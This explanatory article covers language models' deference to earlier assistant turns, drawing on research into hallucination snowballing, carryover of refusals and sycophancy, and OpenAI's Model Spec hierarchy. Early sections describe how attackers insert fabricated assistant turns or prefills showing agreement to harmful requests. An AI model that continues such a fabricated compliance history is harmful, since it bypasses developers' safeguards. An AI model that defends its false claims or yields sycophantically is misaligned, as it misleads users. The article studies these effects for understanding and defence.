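# Deference of language models to their own earlier turns, genuine or fabricated

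## What a model sees of its earlier turns

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, that text includes the assistant's earlier replies, and models tend to stay consistent with them. A model that has given a wrong answer will often defend it, sometimes with further false claims, an effect researchers call hallucination snowballing. Attackers who control the transcript can exploit this tendency by inserting replies the assistant never gave. If an inserted reply agrees to a harmful request, the model may carry on as if the agreement were real.

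A turn is one message in a conversation, labeled as either the user's or the assistant's. A genuine turn is an assistant turn that the model produced in this conversation. A fabricated turn is one that someone else wrote or edited and presented to the model as its own. A fabricated compliance history is a transcript in which fabricated turns show the assistant agreeing to or answering a harmful request. Deference is the tendency to continue in line with an earlier assistant turn when the model would answer differently without it. It differs from sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user, because the influence comes from text labeled as the model's own.

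### Memory between replies

By default, a chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. The application stores the transcript and resends all of it each time the user writes something. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that each request has to carry the full history. Anthropic is also testing an exception in which its servers hold the conversation for a short time and the developer sends only what is new, but the reply still depends on the transcript.

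Sometimes the transcript is incomplete. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to select the relevant part of a long history for each request, and OpenAI (2025) describes how ChatGPT cuts down conversations that grow too long, favouring the newest and most relevant material. The user may not realise this has happened. A model can therefore lose sight of a turn it really wrote, while still seeing a fabricated turn that somebody has put in the transcript, just as it sees everything else there.

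An example in Anthropic's guide shows how little separates a genuine earlier turn from a fabricated one. A developer first sends Claude the greeting "Hello, Claude", and the model answers "Hello!". In the next example, the developer sends three turns together: the same greeting, "Hello!" as the assistant's reply, and a new user message asking for a description of large language models. Anthropic counts 12 input tokens (words or fragments of words) for the first request and 30 for the second, which includes the earlier turns. The assistant turn in the second request matches the model's earlier answer, but the developer typed it. Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude".

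A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Some of these are special tokens, which don't stand for words but mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. In a sample from the first edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a marker opens the message, the word "assistant" follows, further markers introduce the recipient and the content, and a last marker closes the turn. Other companies use other markers, and Google labels the assistant "model". In OpenAI's scheme, the application always sets the role, not the model, so the label shows only that whoever assembled the transcript attributed the message to the assistant.

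In the three-turn example, the middle turn becomes an opening marker, a role label, the tokens of "Hello!" and a closing marker. This sequence is the same whether the "Hello!" was copied or typed, so nothing in the model's input shows where the greeting came from, and the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next.

The argument depends on the fabricated and genuine turns having the same words, and outside toy examples they usually don't. People who fabricate turns tend to write things the model would have been unlikely to write, which may be a clue that the turn is fabricated. Genuine replies can also contain more than visible text. Claude's may include reasoning blocks and calls to outside tools, which Anthropic tells developers to send back unchanged. The reasoning blocks carry a signature string that nobody could plausibly make up by hand, but a plain text turn needs no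 such block, as the typed "Hello!" shows. With OpenAI's models, the developer may never receive the hidden reasoning, so even a faithful copy of the visible history can give a model its earlier conclusion without the steps that led to it.

### Where the text can go wrong

Wrong or inserted assistant text can sit in three places, and experiments on one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

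The earlier text that a model defers to can be part of the reply it is still writing. If a model wrongly begins its answer to a yes-or-no question with "No", every later token depends on that "No". The model cannot remove it and can only add a correction. If the model reasons in a separate passage before answering, it may catch the mistake before the user sees it, though it cannot remove mistakes from its reasoning either, and later tokens there depend on them too.

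Fabricated text can also sit in a prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of the assistant's current reply and that the model must continue. In Anthropic's example, the developer gives Claude a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant and supplies the start of the answer, up to the bracket before the letter. Claude then adds "C". A prefill looks to the model like a reply it has partly written, so researchers can use one to create a bad start. On the Claude models that accept prefills, the interface treats extended thinking as off whenever one is present, even if the developer has asked for it, so an experiment that uses a prefill there tests a model that has had no chance to reason first.

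The remaining place is a completed past turn. A marker has closed the turn, a user message has followed, and the model is starting a new reply. It can open with "My earlier answer was wrong" without breaking off mid-sentence, which makes an error easier to correct here than in the middle of a clause. Whether models make such corrections has to be tested by experiment.

Developers' access to these places is changing. By late 2026, Anthropic's interface accepted prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returned an error for newer ones. Anthropic had also retired Sonnet 4.5 and begun to phase out Opus 4.5 on its own platforms. The newer models still accept past assistant turns that the developer wrote, and the guide's three-turn example runs on one of them, Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own hardware controls the entire token sequence and can insert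 text anywhere.

A wrong sentence in one of a model's earlier turns may have been written by the model or inserted by someone else. Researchers often insert errors because this is easier than waiting for the model to make them, but an inserted error is a fair substitute only to the extent that the model might have written it.

### Why models carry on in the same vein

The main reason is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each token of an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. Human text is mostly consistent over short distances. A character who claims to have been in Paris will usually keep talking like somebody who was there, and an essay that opens with a thesis goes on to argue for it. A good predictor has to reproduce this consistency even when the earlier text is wrong, because a writer who makes a mistake in one paragraph seldom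 corrects it in the next.

Deference can be written as a difference between two probabilities. Let *h* be the rest of the transcript, *a* an earlier assistant turn, and *y* the answer that fits with *a*. Then

deference = P(*y* given *h* and *a*) − P(*y* given *h* alone).

A large positive value means that the turn itself shifted the answer. The formula has no term for who wrote *a*. A positive value can be desirable, since a model that ignored *a* would do worse if *a* contained the result of a long, correct calculation. It is a problem when *a* is false or when *y* is something the model should refuse.

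Further training, called post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reproduce good replies in a set of example conversations. In preference training, a judge picks the better of two replies to the same message, and the model is trained to make replies like that one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

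Post-training uses text in the form of dialogues. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on lists of messages in which the model plays only the assistant, and Anthropic tells developers that it trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. Training on dialogues probably strengthens deference in two ways. First, in most example dialogues the earlier assistant turns are sound and the next reply builds on them, so the model rarely sees a case where it should reject what the assistant just said. Second, when a model trains on conversations it generated, the text under the assistant label is its own, which researchers call on-policy. Off-policy text, which comes from another source, would then be rare under that label, and the model would have had little chance to learn to be cautious about it. How much of this applies to any particular product depends on its training data, which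 companies mostly keep private.

### The rank of assistant messages in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives earlier assistant messages no authority. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, in which higher levels override lower ones. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system messages, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context alone can set aside. Assistant messages sit below all of these, in a level called "No Authority", with tool outputs and quoted or untrusted text. OpenAI adds that the assistant should not let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles.

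Under this rule, an earlier "yes" from the assistant gives no permission, whoever wrote it, so the model does not need to detect a fabricated compliance history. This helps because OpenAI defines an assistant message as one "sampled from the language model" but also states explicitly that developers may send assistant messages the model never generated.

The rule helps much less with honest mistakes. Authority in the Model Spec is authority to give instructions, and a wrong date in an earlier turn is not an instruction. A model could therefore follow the chain of command fully and still treat its own earlier error as fact. OpenAI also wants the model to lean towards assuming that earlier context still matters when it is hard to tell whether the user has changed the subject. A user can give the content of an assistant turn authority by referring to it, as in "go with the second option you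 gave me".

OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current edition, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports from the change log that the chain of command is among the parts that changed. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who worked from a comparison of the old and new texts, judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. His verdict on the hierarchy as a whole makes it likely that assistant messages still rank at the bottom, but does not establish that the 2025 sentence about the model's own previous messages survives word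 for word.

All of this describes a target that models may not yet meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can fall short of it. One reason it gives is that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. So a model could learn to refuse after the particular bad openings in its training examples but remain as deferential to its earlier turns as before everywhere else.

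### One disposition or two

Language models might defend their own errors and follow fabricated compliance histories for the same reason: they give weight to whatever text appears under the assistant label and continue in line with it. If this single-disposition hypothesis is right, training that reduces one behaviour should also reduce the other. A model trained to retract its own arithmetic mistakes should become harder to manipulate with an invented history. Recovery training, which uses examples where a correction or refusal follows a bad start, should make a model more willing to admit that it got a date wrong, even if all the examples involve harmful requests.

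The rival hypothesis is that standing by a wrong answer and going along with a fabricated history of compliance are separate dispositions that only look alike. A model may stand by a wrong answer because it still lacks the knowledge to correct it, in which case being more willing to reconsider would not help. A fabricated history may work for reasons that have little to do with commitment to earlier turns. It could make a harmful request look routine, or give the model examples to imitate. If this hypothesis is right, developers would need separate remedies, and progress on one problem would be little evidence of progress on the other.

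Neither hypothesis starts with a decisive advantage. The formula for deference favours a single disposition, since the same kind of conditioning on earlier text occurs in both settings. The way developers organise their work suggests two. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the latest Model Spec lists failures that originate with the model separately from harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties. A model defending its own mistake would therefore fall under a different heading from a model deferring to a forged history. However, the list sorts risks by where they start, and risks with different origins can still share a mechanism.

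The most direct way to test whether deference to past errors and deference to forged agreements share a cause is to train a model against one and measure the other. Comparing models already on the market is weaker evidence, because a newer model may do better on both just because it knows more and has had more safety training. If the cause is a general habit of staying consistent with earlier turns, the same habit would also let a model stick to an agreed format or follow a plan from ten messages back, and training against it could damage these abilities. A mixed result is also possible. A single disposition might govern unfinished replies, where the pull of the previous words is strongest, while errors and forged agreements in completed turns affect the model differently.

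## Defending a first mistake within one reply

Deference is simplest to study within a single reply, where the model itself wrote the misleading text only a few words earlier. In the best-known experiment, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it was not and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The paper calls cases like this hallucination snowballing, where a model supports its mistake with a hallucination (a fluent false statement) that it rejects when asked about it separately.

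### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions in which justifying a wrong answer requires a specific false claim. The first set asks whether a number is prime, using 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The right answer is always yes, and justifying a "No" requires a false factorisation. The second asks whether any US senator both represented a particular state and attended a particular college. The answer is always no, and justifying a "Yes" requires naming a senator. The third lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asks whether a route connects two of them. The answer is again always no, and justifying a "Yes" requires a flight that isn't listed.

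The researchers put the questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%, both well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Scores that low come from a bias towards the wrong word. Every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model that tends to call large numbers composite would get most of the questions about primes wrong, and a model with the opposite habit would get most of them right. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of either model's skill at arithmetic, or of which model was better.

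Each wrong answer came with a justification that contained a false claim. Zhang and colleagues turned that claim into a question, such as whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and put it to the same model in a new session without the original question or the wrong answer. On average over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims later rejected |
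|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |
| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |

The averages combine very different results, since ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factors. The check is also weaker for the primes than for the other sets. The correct answer to every divisibility question is no, so a model that tends to answer "No" to questions about large numbers would get the original question wrong and then pass the check without testing divisibility. That tendency cannot explain the results for flights or senators, where a model had to answer "Yes" first and "No" afterwards. GPT-4 did that in 740 of 877 cases, which is good evidence that the effect is real.

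### Early commitment and problems that need several steps

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model commits to an answer before explaining it and the problem is too long to solve in one step. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The researchers cite a theoretical result that this computation can solve only problems that split into many parallel parts. Finding a route through a network of flights is not such a problem, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, and testing for primes probably isn't either. A model that has to open with "Yes" or "No" must therefore sometimes choose before it could have worked out the answer, and it then bases its explanation on that choice.

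The theory holds only for inputs above a certain size, and Zhang and colleagues do not establish that five-digit primes are large enough. It also does not explain well why GPT-4 got 87% of the senator questions wrong, since finding a senator who attended a certain college is mostly a matter of recall. Committing to an answer early may cause more of the errors than the computational limit does.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, which prompts the model to reason before it answers, cut the error rate from 60% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 3.9% for GPT-4. Neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions. In 55 of its 58 remaining errors, however, GPT-4 still made a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, barely changed the error rates. At the highest setting tested, they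 were 81.7% for GPT-4 and 58.5% for ChatGPT.

A year later, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) published a longer version under the same title, with results that make step-by-step prompting look less dependable. The step-by-step prompt did not help Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, which was wrong about 67% of the time with or without it. The researchers also combined three questions into one, asking for example which of three numbers were not prime. Even with the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60% of the combined questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 57% wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to an answer too early.

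As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on questions followed by a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect" and then the right solution, because published text seldom shows a writer taking back a mistake. They did not test the idea.

### One false claim after another in long answers

Yes/no questions push a model to give its verdict first, but in an ordinary long answer an error can come anywhere. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured what tends to follow such an error. The paper is a single-author July 2026 preprint from Obviously Wrong, a small San Francisco company, so its figures need more caution than a replicated result.

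Chakrabarti collected long factual answers from several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with their reasoning mode switched off. A Claude model with web search then split each answer into separate claims and marked each as supported or unsupported by what it found. The relative risk compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim:

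relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported).

A relative risk of 1 would mean that an error has no bearing on the next claim. Across all answers, the relative risk rose from 1.28 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 2.85 in one with 8 billion. Some of the added risk is not due to snowballing, because a model that knows nothing about a topic will get most of its claims wrong anyway. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation using only answers with at least one supported and one unsupported claim. The relative risk was lower but still rose with size, from 1.08 to 1.71. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns of rates.

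| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

In models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, an unsupported claim adds about 20 percentage points to the risk of another, whatever the model's size. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster is true of the ratio between the risk after an unsupported claim and the risk after a supported one. That ratio keeps rising with size because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. The smallest model could not have had a high ratio, because it was already wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim. Snowballing therefore accounts for a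 growing share of a shrinking number of errors, which is less alarming than the paper's title suggests.

The ratio also cannot show that one error causes the next. A model may know a lot about a well-known scientist's discoveries but little about her childhood, so its errors would appear together in the part about her childhood even if none caused another.

To test causation, Chakrabarti ran a larger model of the same family alongside the one writing the answer. Whenever the larger model strongly favoured a word that the smaller one underrated, the procedure adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for the next few tokens, then let it continue. The adjustment made words less likely if the two models disagreed about them unusually strongly in either direction, while keeping the models' average disagreement the same. Across six models from three families, the share of unsupported claims in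 the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it fell from 35% to 13%. In the Qwen3 models and those from OLMo, an open family from the research institute Ai2, widening the disagreement did not help and sometimes did harm, so the gain probably did not come from disturbing the text in general.

Chakrabarti calls the reduction a ceiling because it requires a better model at every step. Each figure also comes from the best of several settings, chosen after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests started from only about 20 answers per model. The procedure leaves the original false claim in place, so it does not measure how much harm that claim does. Replacing the claim with a true one and counting the later errors would measure that harm more directly.

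A second version of the intervention acted only on the words between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. That result is weaker than it sounds because Chakrabarti picked cases in which the second claim had been false, so the comparison group was wrong 100% of the time by design. Anything that led the model to choose different words would have prevented some of those false claims.

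### Why the model's own uncertainty gives little warning

Monitoring a model's uncertainty as it writes may miss snowballing, because the uncertainty fades soon after the first unsupported claim. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens and low when it is concentrated on one. In Chakrabarti's data, entropy jumps at the first unsupported claim and then loses half of that jump in less than one token. The disagreement with the larger model lasts several times longer. Once the model has written a wrong name, the words that usually follow such a name are easy to predict, so entropy falls even though the text is still wrong.

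Chakrabarti also gives a mathematical reason. Let *p* be the model's probability for a token and *q* the larger model's, and let *δ* = log *p* − log *q* be their disagreement. The average of *δ*², taken over tokens that the model might write, splits exactly into two parts:

average of *δ*² = (average of *δ*)² + variance of *δ*.

The model's entropy affects only the average. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls decoding risk, depends on the probability the larger model would assign to each candidate token, which the smaller model can't access. Any warning system that uses only the model's own probabilities has the same limitation. Such a system could still work if entropy tracked the variance, but in these measurements the two diverge almost immediately.

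The preprint also tests semantic entropy, a method that samples many answers to the same question and checks whether they agree in meaning. Scores were 28% to 34% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error in a run, although follow-on errors were nearly four times as common. Part of that drop may come from how Chakrabarti's version classifies the repeated answers, each of which can support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. A detail invented to support an earlier invention will seldom appear in the other answers, and the method counts its absence as agreement.

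Chakrabarti goes further and calls the failure "invisible to the model itself", but Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when asked about them in a separate session. Both results can hold if the information is available to the model but does not show up as uncertainty while it is writing. Asking again in a new conversation may be a better check than watching the model's confidence.

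### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a long working-out before they reply, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original three sets on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gave 2,500 problems to two versions of a small Qwen3 model, one of which reasons at length. For each wrong answer, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the step contained a factual error, asked the small model about that fact in a standalone question. Nearly 70% of the errors concerned facts that the small model then got right, and a second judge model gave a similar result. The reasoning version made far fewer mistakes overall, but most of its remaining mistakes also concerned facts it got right when asked separately.

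Zhang and colleagues used the same check. It shows that models which reason first still make errors they can recognise. It does not show that these errors snowball, because the steps before the faulty one may all have been correct. Hu and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards each step for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the same problem. In the version without long reasoning, errors on known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers.

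Other researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning and observe how it continues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the results into three behaviours. After a false step about which part of a cell produces energy, for example, a model may carry on correctly as if the step were not there, point out the mistake, or build its answer on it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite such an error. A false step therefore does not always lead to snowballing, though a model can also reach the right answer by ignoring its written reasoning rather than correcting it. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to reject than a model's own.

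### Consistency or plain conditioning

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models make false claims to stay consistent with what they have already said. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because a fresh session removes the original question, the wrong answer and the model's authorship of that answer all at once. The better performance in a fresh session shows only that something in the earlier text misled the model.

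A simpler explanation is that false text leads to false predictions, whoever wrote it. After "No, it can be factored into", almost any natural continuation is a pair of numbers, and for a prime every such pair is wrong. If that is the whole explanation, the same false sentence should mislead a model equally under the assistant's name, the user's name or no name. But if models defer more to their own statements, the sentence should mislead them more under the assistant's name, and an attacker would have a reason to put fabricated text there instead of elsewhere in the transcript.

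Text can mislead a model that has no earlier answer to defend. Hu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to maths problems without changing the solutions, and accuracy fell by 6 to 15 percentage points. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes a financial-analysis pipeline of four AI agents working in sequence. The researchers put 346 errors into the first stage, and 23.7% reached the final output undetected, although the later agents had not written them. But those agents had reason to trust what they received, so this may be ordinary reliance on a source.

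*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines how models begin short factual answers. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had put at least 20% of its probability on tokens that could begin the right one. Usually it wrote one of those tokens and then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Levine". Writing "Adam" makes both surnames more likely, but it is not a false claim that the model then has to defend. The 16% to 47% range overstates how often the model had the right answer available, since a model that was going to write "Levine" all along would also put a high probability on "Adam".

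There is also evidence that models favour text presented as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model prompted again with its first answer in view tended to stick with that answer, but that the tendency nearly disappeared when the model was told the answer came from a different model of similar size. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's.

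Conditioning on earlier text is enough to explain snowballing within a reply, without assuming that the model wants to be consistent. The two labelling experiments suggest that a model's belief about who wrote an answer can add to the effect when the answer comes back in a later prompt. Neither experiment tested text in the middle of an unfinished reply, where everything already carries the assistant's label and there is no second author to compare.

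## Mistakes and refusals that persist from turn to turn

Snowballing happens within one reply. The model can start afresh in the next, so a mistake may or may not carry over. Researchers can test this by asking a series of questions in one conversation and measuring whether a mistake or refusal makes another more likely. Simhi, Barez and colleagues did this for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in *Old Habits Die Hard* (ICML 2026). They call the tendency of a behaviour to repeat itself a carryover effect.

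### Conversations made from neighbouring questions

The researchers built their conversations from existing question sets. To test for hallucination, they used general-knowledge questions with short answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. To test for refusal, they used requests from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. In the sycophancy conversations, the user proposes either a wrong answer with great confidence or the right answer with a lot of self-doubt. A reply is sycophantic if it accepts the wrong answer or fails to confirm the right one.

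To keep each conversation on one topic, a program started from a random question and repeatedly picked the remaining question closest to it in meaning. Each conversation was a run of consecutive questions from this chain, and the model answered each question with its earlier answers in its context. Three openly released models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, each held 100 conversations per question set.

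The model therefore wrote every assistant turn except the first, which the researchers wrote as a demonstration. In the refusal conversations, this first turn is a refusal.

The researchers classified replies by matching them against lists of phrases. The list for refusals includes "I apologize", but also "do not" and "unable", which could easily appear in a helpful answer. They checked 900 replies by hand and found 6.5% mislabelled. Random mislabelling would make a behaviour look less persistent than it is, so such errors probably did not create the effect.

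### Two states and a trace

Simhi and colleagues treat each conversation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here there are two states: a reply either shows the behaviour (+) or does not (−). Counting how often one state follows the other gives four probabilities, and the trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

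trace = P(+ given +) + P(− given −).

Suppose the previous reply makes no difference. The model then shows the behaviour with some probability *p* whatever happened before, so the two terms are *p* and 1 − *p*, and the trace is 1 however common the behaviour is. Since P(− given −) equals 1 − P(+ given −), the definition can also be written as

trace − 1 = P(+ given +) − P(+ given −).

The amount above 1 is the rate of the behaviour after a reply that shows it minus the rate after a reply that doesn't. Chakrabarti does the same subtraction for single claims, taking the error rate after unsupported claims minus the rate after supported ones.

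On SORRY-Bench, the three models on average refused 90% of requests that came after a refusal and 33% of those that came after an answer, a gap of 57 percentage points (trace 0.67 + 0.90 = 1.57). On TriviaQA, 44% of answers that followed a wrong answer were wrong, compared with 32% of those that followed a right one, a gap of 12 points (trace 0.68 + 0.44 = 1.12).

If the chain describes the conversation fairly well, the excess over 1 also determines how quickly the influence fades, because each further reply multiplies the gap by that excess. The 57-point gap for refusals would shrink to about 32 points by the second reply and 6 points by the fifth, while the 12-point gap for TriviaQA errors would shrink to about 1 point by the second. Simhi and colleagues also found that the immediately preceding reply matters most, though replies two and three places back still have a small influence.

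The table shows the trace for each question set. The column for similar neighbours has the main results, and the two columns to its right come from checks on the design.

| Question set | Similar neighbours (3 models) | Shuffled questions (3 models) | Same question, different previous reply (Llama) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
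| Errors, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 | not tested | not tested |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Sycophancy, user hesitant and right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Sycophancy, user confident and wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

### Refusals persist more than errors

Refusals have the highest traces in the main results, far above those for factual errors. Deference can therefore protect a model as well as mislead it. If a user is refused something harmful and then asks for something closely related, a model that stays consistent with its refusal does what its developers want. Training models to give less weight to all their earlier turns could weaken this protection.

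The same tendency makes models less safe after they have answered a harmful request. The models refused 73% of SORRY-Bench requests overall, but only 33% of those that came after a request they had answered. The results do not show how often a refusal carries over to a harmless follow-up question, because both refusal sets consist of requests chosen to test refusal. If this happens often, part of the protection that earlier refusals provide is over-refusal.

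Simhi and colleagues also ran the error and sycophancy questions on two closed models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wrong answers carried over about as much as in the open models on Natural Questions and less on TriviaQA. The highest trace was 1.40, for Opus 4.5 failing to confirm a hesitant user's right answer, but the same model showed no carryover (0.99) in accepting a confident user's mistake. The researchers left out the refusal sets, which had shown the strongest carryover in the open models, because the companies' own filters can block requests before the model answers.

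### The angle between internal states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the open models. Each layer of a network turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. The researchers recorded this state at the first token of every reply, in a layer 85% of the way through the network. They then measured the angle between the average state for replies that showed the behaviour and the average state for replies that did not. A wide angle means that the model's state at the start of a refusal, for example, differs clearly from its state at the start of an answer.

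Depending on the model and question set, the angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals, between 15 and 28 for sycophancy, and between 6 and 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of three models and six question sets, the rank correlation between the angle and the trace was 0.78 (1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order). But the cases cluster by behaviour, with hallucinations at the low end. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because refusal is both more distinct and more persistent than hallucination, without the distinctness causing the persistence.

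The conference page for *Old Habits Die Hard* describes a "geometric trap", in which earlier replies confine the model's internal state to one region that is hard to leave. The results from conversations with shuffled questions count against this. The angles hardly changed (Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench went from 67 to 69 degrees), but the trace on SORRY-Bench fell from 1.57 to 1.09, so a wide angle was evidently not enough to trap the models.

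The results on movement between states are also mixed. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its internal state turned through only 77% of the full angle on average, which Simhi and colleagues interpret as a remnant of the earlier state. On SORRY-Bench, however, where persistence was among the strongest, it turned through 94%. The researchers acknowledge that their results are mixed and that their correlation does not establish a cause.

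### The influence of history or the similarity of questions

Placing similar questions next to each other brings back the problem with Chakrabarti's ratio, because errors cluster where a model knows little, even if none causes another. Refusals can cluster too, because two neighbouring requests about the same kind of weapon are likely to be equally alarming, and a model may refuse both on their merits. Either kind of clustering pushes the trace above 1 without any deference.

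Shuffling the questions removes that problem, because each question's neighbour is then random and any remaining dependence must come from the conversation. The remaining dependence is small, at 4 to 9 points for refusals and 0 to 1 point for errors. Simhi and colleagues conclude that history influences a model mainly when the topic stays the same. That is plausible, but shuffling removes both the coherence of the conversation and the similarity between neighbouring questions, so the drop could equally mean that similarity caused most of the original effect.

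A better check, run on Llama alone, compared answers to the same questions after a reply with the behaviour and after one without it. The traces were 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal sets and 1.03 for both error sets. Refusals still persisted more than errors, but the gap for refusals shrank from almost 60 points to between 5 and 17. The comparison is rough because the larger figures average three models. The check also drew on a pool of only 200 questions, so neighbouring questions were probably less alike than in the main experiment, which may have weakened a real influence.

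Even when the question is fixed, the user's previous message differs along with the assistant's reply, so the effect of the reply is not isolated. Models tend to refuse the more harmful requests, and reading such a request might make a model more careful regardless of how it replied. Separating the two effects would require conversations with identical user messages in which only the assistant's reply changes.

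### Instructions revealed piece by piece

The questions in these conversations could each be answered alone. In ordinary use, a later message often completes an earlier one, and an early answer may be wrong only because the user had not finished explaining. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

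The experiment used 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and each instruction was split into small pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long he will take to get ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A second language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the model could make several attempts.

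When an instruction was split across several messages, models scored on average 39% lower than when it came whole in one message. They kept about 95% of their score when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so the splitting itself did little harm. The drop appeared in all 15 models, including the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it also appeared with only two pieces.

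Laban and colleagues ran every case ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less dependable. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but the outcome depended heavily on how a particular conversation went. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had an unreliability of around 30 points.

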